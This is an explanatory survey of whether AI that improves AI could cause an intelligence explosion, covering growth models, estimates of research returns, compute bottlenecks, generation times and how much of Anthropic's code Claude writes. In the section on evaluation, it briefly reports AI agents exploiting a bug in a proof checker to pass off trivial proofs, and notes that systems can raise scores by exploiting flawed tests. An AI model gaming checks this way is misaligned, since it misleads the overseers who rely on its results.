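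Brain size alone does not explain the difference, because elephants and some whales have larger brains than people. In *New report*, an announcement of his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky warned against treating the growth of human ancestors' brains as direct evidence of how intelligence increases with size. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so he inferred that brains kept growing because each addition brought a larger advantage than before, presumably thanks to better wiring. This supports the idea that better algorithms make extra hardware more valuable. The inference is uncertain, since living in larger groups could also have made the same amount of intelligence more useful for survival.

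A limit on the size of animal brains is weak evidence of a limit on machines. In several separate lineages, including whales, elephants and people, brains grew to a broadly similar number of neurons and then stopped. Some people think this might mean that they were close to a limit on useful size. But an animal also has to feed its brain, carry it and give birth to young with large heads, and a data centre faces none of these constraints.

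### Does intelligence depend on culture?

Chollet made a deeper objection in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that a brain is intelligent only in combination with a body, an environment and a culture that supplies language, tools and problems worth solving. A child who grows up without human contact does not invent science, however good the child's brain. People with extremely high IQ scores do not usually make extraordinary discoveries either. In his view, most human ability lies in civilisation, which has improved itself through the work of billions of people, so a better artificial brain would soon be limited by its surroundings.

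The objection weakens the chimpanzee argument, because people 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours and did not go to the Moon. Much of the present gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people have built up since then. But culture can't explain the whole gap, because chimpanzees that psychologists raised at home in the twentieth century did not acquire language as children do.

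AI systems also start with a culture, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. A group of AI systems could add to that knowledge, and Genewein and colleagues listed several advantages that digital minds have in doing so. An AI system can have a far larger working memory than a person, move to better hardware and make exact copies of itself, including everything it has learned. The copies can then pool the changes each makes to its parameters as it learns, whereas people must put their knowledge into words and teach it. Genewein and colleagues thought it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually develop much faster than human culture.

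Genewein and colleagues also reported a counter-argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who holds that people's slow communication is partly an advantage. Because people can say so little of what they think, they have to form compact ideas about the world and one another. Machines that exchange huge amounts of data may need such ideas less and may not develop them. Training on human text seems to pass on some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues considered it unclear whether this is enough.

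Chollet's argument is strongest against a lone machine that becomes superintelligent by thinking in isolation. It is weaker against millions of copies that use human knowledge, run experiments and learn from one another, because they would have their own environment and culture. Their speed of improvement would still depend partly on how quickly they could get results from the outside world.

### Limits that no intelligence escapes

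Genewein and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for large groups of systems, but they also listed limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Some come from physics. No signal can travel faster than light, and Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase information. Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can compute, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some experiments cannot run faster than the process they study.

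Mathematics imposes a different kind of limit. For some problems, the only known methods that always find the answer take exponentially more work as the problem grows. In a search through every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, for example, each additional choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times more powerful could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. All 23 orders of magnitude available with energy captured on Earth would allow about 76 more. But these limits describe the hardest cases, and good approximations often need much less work.

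Other problems have no general solution. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that any consistent system of axioms capable of basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. More computing power does not remove either limit, although a machine could still settle many individual cases that people cannot.

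Missing information can limit even a perfect reasoner. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, measurements a million times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days. And no amount of thought can recover a fact that has left no trace in the available evidence.

These limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledged that the limits do not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or return the climate to its pre-industrial state.

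## Would AI that improves AI speed up or slow down?

AI research done by AI would accelerate if each improvement added research capacity faster than it made the next improvement harder to find. If difficulty grew faster, research would slow down. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Current estimates suggest that the two effects are nearly balanced, and the data are too poor to show which is stronger.

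### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In his 2013 essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky described the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its own hardware or algorithms. He argued that the history of technology understates the likely return, because human brains stayed the same throughout. Chip performance grew exponentially for decades, and if the designers had been running on their own chips, each new chip would also have made them faster. Yudkowsky wanted each side of the debate to state its expected returns as a formal curve, so that historical evidence could rule some of the curves out.

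The essay followed a 2008 online debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book. The economist Robin Hanson expected progress in AI to come from many small advances spread across many firms, and doubted that one system could improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the economy behind. One of his examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory built tools such as the mouse in the 1960s and used them to build better ones, but never overtook the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that the tools had helped with only a small part of the work, and the brains doing the rest had not changed. Both men could be right about Engelbart, since a feedback loop can be too weak to accelerate progress.

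### The growth equation

Several recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it stands for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computation supplies.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A increases.
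- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ shows how well research divides among people working at the same time, and is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
- β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, and is greater than 0. The larger β is, the more research it takes to raise A by a further 1 per cent.

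Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Jones explained that economic growth had been steady because the number of researchers had kept increasing.

AI changes the result because better software then supplies more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and C is the amount of computation it runs on. The research labour is then L = C × A, as Ord sets out in his account of these models. Putting this into the equation gives:

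dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If computation is fixed, whether this rate rises or falls as the software improves depends only on how λ compares with β. The rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, the rate stays constant, so growth is exponential.

A's doubling time is proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The first ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take about 40 months, and the next ten take just over five weeks. If instead λ is 0.5 and β is 1, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and the first ten doublings take 75 years.

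In the accelerating case, A would reach infinity after 41 months. Real growth would stop following the equation before then, partly because each round of improvement takes time.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to software research, or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from work done by people, before AI does any of it. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows 60 per cent faster than effort, r is 1.6, and growth accelerates when r is above 1.

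Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for λ/β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. In the accelerating example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

Ord also pointed out that the equation describes an "efficiency explosion", in which the same chips supply more and more labour of the same quality, rather than an explosion of intelligence. He considered this something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research that made it more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if AI can do all of the research and the labour is useful without more chips for experiments.

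### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gathers estimates of r from several fields. Epoch AI calculated all but the last.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
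| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They considered computer vision the most relevant to advanced AI. Between 2012 and 2022, researchers in that field halved the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy about every nine months, and Epoch compared this rate with the growth in the number of people in the field. The 90 per cent range for r ran from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate leaves open whether progress would accelerate. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson made a much rougher estimate by dividing the typical algorithm's efficiency gain, 28 per cent a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 per cent a year.

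Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates upwards. Developers also improve AI systems after training, for example with better prompts and tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. They thought this might as much as double r, and that new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. Their best guess was that r lay between about 1 and 4. That range depends heavily on the adjustments, which have little data behind them.

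The evidence has other weaknesses. Most of it concerns the cost of training AI, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of using AI after training. A count of researchers also ignores changes in their ability. The most serious problem is that researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress may have come from larger experiments rather than the researchers' own work. Each increase in computing power may also have made new ideas easy to find, which would stop happening if computing power stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson therefore cut their range for r to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with constant hardware. They also expected r to fall eventually, since it must reach zero when no further software improvement is possible.

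Progress could still be fast with a value below 1, because automation would raise the pace before diminishing returns reduced it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that millions of automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. The initial speedup could be smaller if early systems needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought.

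Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and the fifth takes under five days.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a laboratory with a million new researchers and no new chips might spend most of its time waiting for results. The severity of this compute bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computation leads a laboratory to use 2 per cent more computation per researcher, σ is 2.

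Small differences in σ have large effects on research effort. Suppose a laboratory starts with equal amounts of labour and computation, which are equally important, and its labour then increases a millionfold while its computation stays fixed. In the standard formula, research effort grows as follows.

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
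| 2 | about 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what acceleration requires in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter because only part of λ counts. If σ is below 1, fixed computation caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu thought this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

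Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI developers between 2014 and 2024: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each company and year, they collected or estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of AI chips and the amount of computation used, which gave them 27 observations. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which would make computation and labour easy to substitute for each other.

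Another version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computation. Researchers may learn little about the largest models from tests on small ones, so useful experiments may have to grow as the leading models grow. The number of experiments a company can run is therefore defined as its research computation divided by the computation it uses to train its models. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

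The estimates disagree because computation became cheaper while full-sized experiments became more expensive. Models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation. If computation is the input that matters, their spending shifted towards it as it got cheaper, which suggests that it could replace labour. But if the input that matters is full-sized experiments, the companies devoted more of their budgets to them even as they got more expensive, which suggests that the companies could not do without them.

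Both versions have problems. The basic model relies on better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The version based on experiments needs figures for research computation that the companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computation as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-sized experiments stayed constant, and they warned that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

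Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That makes the ratio of experiments to training nine to one, compared with Whitfill and Wu's one to three, though the categories may not match exactly.

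Eth and Davidson thought AI might find ways around the bottleneck. Better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are informative, but not if experiments have to keep up with the leading models, because the same software makes those models more powerful too. Researchers can also extrapolate from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not remove the bottleneck, however good it is. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and no one has shown whether they would.

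### Capability and efficiency

The growth equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objected that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divided AI research into tasks and distinguished progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computation.

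Progress accelerates in his model only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same amount of computation has to cover all of them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

Efficiency returns measure how fast efficiency grows relative to research staff. Tadepalli estimated that efficiency had been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. This gave returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

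Capability returns are harder to estimate because no one has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46 per cent of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, he calculated that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He estimated capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate is reliable only if METR's tasks have the same spread of lengths as real AI research tasks and length is a good guide to difficulty. For example, a short decision about which experiment to run may be harder to automate than a long programming job.

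Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with acceleration and with either kind of progress holding it back. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. He warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. At the central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion.

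Estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. One of Tadepalli's sources is based on the falling price of AI that reaches a fixed score on a science test. It implies growth of about 3.2-fold a year, which would make efficiency returns about 1.4. Another, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, implies growth of only about 9 per cent a year, which would make efficiency returns about 0.1. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but found that all except a factor of about 2.6 came from methods whose benefits depend on scale.

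If software progress depends this much on scale, it could stall when computing stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the dependence arose because researchers expected more computing every year and had little reason to look for methods that work without it. If computing were fixed, they would look for such methods, although no one knows how many exist.

Tadepalli's model leaves out computation for experiments, so the compute bottleneck could make acceleration less likely than his simulations suggest. Acceleration could also be more likely than they suggest if AI can choose research directions far better than any person, a possibility the model includes only as a gain in efficiency.

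### Is the present loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the AI systems of 2026 already improve AI research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", and it means that growth speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computation stay the same. (They keep the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.) Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

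1. the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort, sustained over time
2. the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more AI capability
3. the percentage gain in AI capability from 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency.

This test is similar to r > 1, but it allows for AI doing only part of the research. They estimated the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Models gain about 6.5 points when effective compute rises 2.7-fold, so one more point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. With a return of 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a one-point better system raises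 research effort by at least 15 per cent.

They then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made programmers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

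The true figure may be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues thought the staff had probably overestimated their gains. Also, when employees work faster, total research effort rises proportionally less, because research needs computation as well as labour.

But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they thought the gain per point was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research inputs only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so even the 9 per cent average would exceed it. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold, and OpenAI has reported a steep rise in the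 computation it uses for AI coding. It is therefore reasonable to judge that the loop was too weak over the past two years as a whole, but that judgement is weak evidence about the next two years.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end when AI has improved the parts of the process it is good at. For example, if a program already runs at half of a chip's potential speed, further improvements can at most double its speed. Progress might also be fast only on problems whose answers a program can check, such as making code run faster. Algorithms could then improve rapidly while the wider economy changed little.

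However, the amount of computation will probably not stay fixed. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build chips and data centres. But the two loops add together, so progress could accelerate even if software improvements alone were not enough.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

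In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that "undersupported growth assumptions" underlie the idea that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. By the 2010s, the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace.

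The best reply is that the same history shows high returns. Over those four decades, transistor numbers doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, which is nearly five doublings in transistor numbers for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson report similar values of r for hardware, about 7 over the long run and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they thought these might be somewhat too high. The fact that ideas get harder to find shows only that β is above 0, whereas β would have to be larger than λ for self-improvement to slow down.

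Thorstad also argued that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. For example, exponentially more computing has brought only steady gains in chess ratings. Bostrom had argued that AI might get easier to improve as it became more powerful, using an example that assumed the intelligence of AI systems doubled every 18 months, in line with hardware and software. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad answered that hardware had brought diminishing returns in intelligence for fifty years, so improvement had been getting harder.

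Like any claim based on chess ratings, this one depends on the choice of scale. Estimates of r avoid that problem by measuring efficiency, which has a natural unit. But a high r would show only that the same chips could do the work of many more researchers. Thorstad could accept that and still doubt that the researchers would become vastly more intelligent.

His strongest point is that a millionfold gain takes about 20 doublings, and r would have to stay above 1 for most of them. The published estimates of r describe research by people, with growing computation, on systems below human parity, so they cannot show what r would be after ten further doublings.

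A shorter burst of progress requires much less. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophical critics, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could still quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety. Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, a 30-fold gain in under a year, would be such a burst.

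## How fast could each round of improvement become, and what would end the growth?

Each round of self-improvement takes time because researchers, human or artificial, have to design, build and test a better system. The length of one round, which Ord calls the *generation time*, limits how fast an intelligence explosion can go, however high the returns to research are. Growth could reach infinity only if generation times shrank rapidly towards zero. That is very unlikely, so a real explosion would probably accelerate, settle at some top speed and then level off.

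### Solomonoff's infinity

The speed explosion, in which AI designs ever faster chips for itself, shows what happens when a model ignores this limit. In its simplest form, infinitely many doublings of chip speed fit into four years:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After each doubling, the time left until the four-year mark equals the time that doubling took, so the total approaches four years but never passes it. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. The twentieth, which completes a millionfold gain, takes two minutes.

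Nobody could design, manufacture and install new chips in two minutes. The series assumes that AI supplies all the labour, that every doubling takes the same amount of work, and that chips can keep getting faster forever. It also assumes that faster chips speed up all the work, including manufacturing.

The original model was more careful. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used c for the size of the computer science community, with the human community counted as 1 and AI added to it. With x for the computing power that a dollar buys and s for yearly spending on AI researchers, his equations amount to:

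dc/dt = s × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Spending adds researchers, who make computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. If a year's spending could buy AI equal to the whole human community at the starting price, c would reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5 years, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long.

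Solomonoff did not expect growth to actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. He thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling steadily, which had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. For the case that takes about 11 years, he expected growth of at least a hundredfold.

### Why shorter rounds matter more than larger gains

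Solomonoff's equations and the models behind r treat improvement as continuous. Ord showed that the result changes when improvement comes in separate rounds. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the gains are.

Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

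- The generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total.
- The gains from the rounds add up to more than any finite limit.

If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take 24 months, which meets the condition on time. If round n instead takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to have a limit. After ten years the loop would have completed about 12,000 rounds, and a round would take about 43 minutes, but growth would still be finite.

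The condition on gains is much easier to meet. If infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, adding the same small amount in every round is enough for the total gain to grow without limit. Even gains that shrink in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ would be enough.

A minimum generation time therefore rules out singular growth, and it can also greatly slow finite growth. In the chip example, if manufacturing and testing take six months of the first two-year round and faster thinking cannot shorten them, every later round also lasts at least six months. The design work takes 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and soon almost no time, but twenty doublings take 13 years instead of just under four.

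Growth can still be *super-exponential*, meaning its percentage rate keeps rising. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would reach about 310 times its starting value after a year, but it would never become infinite.

Rounds of fixed length allow even steeper growth. If a quantity starts at 1 and each yearly round adds the square of its current value, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. If the same rule applies continuously, the quantity reaches infinity after one year. The difference between singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, and super-exponential growth that does not may matter very little to whether AI could get a million times ahead on some measure.

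Data from a limited period cannot show which kind of growth is under way, because the two conditions depend on all future rounds. For example, generation times of 12/n months and 12/n^1.01 months for round n differ by less than a day and a half in each of the first five rounds. Yet growth can reach infinity only with the slightly shorter times, after about 101 years. Ord concluded that measured returns are only limited evidence about an explosion, and that researchers should also track how fast generation times are falling. He suggested that leading AI companies might have to report their generation times.

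### How long a round takes

The loop contains many smaller loops, whose lengths range from seconds to decades.

| Part of the loop | Rough time for one round |
|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | seconds |
| Post-training | one to three weeks for a mid-sized open model |
| Pre-training | seven weeks for the same model, about three months for a leading one |
| Chip design | two to three years |
| Chip factory | two to five years |
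| New method of printing chips | decades |

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Ord roughly estimated that it takes seconds to design better scaffolding, months to improve pre-training and decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. The times for chip design and factories are typical industry figures and vary widely between projects.

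The training times for the open model are those of Olmo 3 Think 32B, built by the research institute Ai2. According to the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary*, pre-training took about 47 days on 1,024 chips and post-training about nine more. Ai2 later continued part of the post-training for 21 days on 224 chips and released the improved model in December 2025. The extension used about half as much chip time as the original post-training but took more than twice as long, so generation time depends partly on how many chips a laboratory assigns.

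Training runs for leading models have so far been getting longer, whereas singular growth requires them to get shorter. Epoch AI found that their length had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, since a developer could do better by waiting for improved chips and algorithms. On the existing trend, runs would reach that limit around 2027. Runs have lengthened because developers have mostly chosen to use better algorithms and more chips to train more capable models rather than to finish sooner.

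Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined what would happen if developers used some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Its central estimate was that, without retraining, AI software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because developers have to use one doubling to halve the training time instead of improving the model. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20 per cent longer.

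Retraining delays progress more if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take months. In one version of Forethought's model, software efficiency goes to infinity in 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the initial training run lasts 30 days and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought acknowledged that infinite efficiency is unrealistic, but the comparison shows how much the length of the initial training run matters. Progress could be faster than the model suggests because it leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better scaffolding.

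Those quick improvements probably could not sustain an explosion alone. Ord thought that an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffolding would soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the same. Early experiments fit this view. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) notes that Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops producing gains after a few rounds.

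### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord thought it plausible that generation times would fall to some minimum while each round kept improving AI by a similar percentage. Growth would then go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine pace.
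4. Improvements run out and growth levels off.

Suppose each round of improvement doubles software efficiency, and the time per round falls from a year to a month and then stays there. Efficiency would go from doubling each year to growing about 4,000-fold a year. At that top speed, a millionfold gain would take 20 months, if efficiency can rise that far. Even much milder feedback could be disruptive. Ord noted that research running at a constant ten times the human pace would deliver a decade of progress every year.

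Progress might also surge and stall repeatedly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a modelling study, describes separate bursts of progress, each ending when researchers exhaust one approach, with the next beginning when they find another. In the same model, even feedback too weak to amplify itself makes human-level AI and superintelligence arrive sooner.

The height of the final plateau depends on which ceiling AI reaches first. Ord lists several:

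- Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner cannot predict everything.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star, and expansion to others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits on computing.
- The best possible neural network may use computation less well than some other kind of program.
- Training data lack some kinds of knowledge, such as skills that people cannot put into words.
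- The AI system that starts the process may have flaws that stop it early.

Forethought examined whether data shortages could stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating and was sceptical that they would. Zhang and colleagues propose a different barrier. They hypothesise that sustained self-improvement may require a system to form and use an adequate description of its own workings, which current language models have not been shown to do. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build more complex ones. This requirement may not apply to AI that designs a separate successor, since human engineers improve AI systems without a complete description of their own brains.

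An explosion could therefore end well below the limits of intelligence, and two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels.

### The evaluation problem

At the end of each round, someone or something must judge whether the new system is better than the old one. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement may stall or go wrong if there is no reliable way to judge systems beyond human ability. Comparing a system's work with human solutions doesn't help once people can't produce solutions that good. A fixed test can also mislead, because a system may raise its score by exploiting flaws in the test.

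In a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheaters. Systems that improve their own code have a related weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own program, relies on outside tests and on standards that people designed.

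The main reply is that AI can help produce the tests. Systems can compete against one another, or one system can set problems for another to solve. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of each game determine who has won. Genewein and colleagues suggest testing more general abilities with open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but such results are infrequent, so each round would take longer. They consider a reliable test of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem.

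Gains in efficiency are easier to check. A laboratory can test whether a new model matches the old one's scores with half the computation, though the new model may be worse at things the tests leave out. Judging whether an AI system chooses better research directions than any person is much harder. The loop might therefore keep making AI cheaper and faster after it had stopped reliably improving AI's judgement.

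### The abstraction barrier

AI may also be unable to go beyond the ideas people have already had. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because only an agent with experience can connect symbols to the physical world. Under this hypothesis, called the *abstraction barrier*, a model trained on human writing can recombine concepts such as force and causality but could not have invented them. Its advantages over people would then be speed and memory.

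Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. That seems right, but no person of Newton's time could have done so either. People needed more than two centuries of further mathematics and experiments, so the model may fail because it lacks evidence rather than because it can't form the concepts.

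Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in 2026. These results go beyond imitating known answers, but they are weak evidence that AI can create the kind of concept Lerchner has in mind, because a new proof or algorithm can consist entirely of existing concepts.

Genewein and colleagues argue that large groups of fast AI systems could far exceed human ability even if each system used only human concepts. They add that new training methods might let AI form its own concepts from raw observations by acting in the world. Learning this way would lengthen each round of improvement, because AI would have to test new concepts about nature by experiment.

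## How much of its own research does AI do today?

AI systems at the leading laboratories now write most of the code and run many of the experiments, but people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. At Anthropic, model capabilities were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. An outside assessment attributed most of this acceleration to AI, though with wide uncertainty.

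### Who writes the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main body of software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding tool, Claude Code. Company leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure is cautious because Anthropic's tracking system misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other software rather than from people.

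The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, which is presumably why nobody had tackled the problem.

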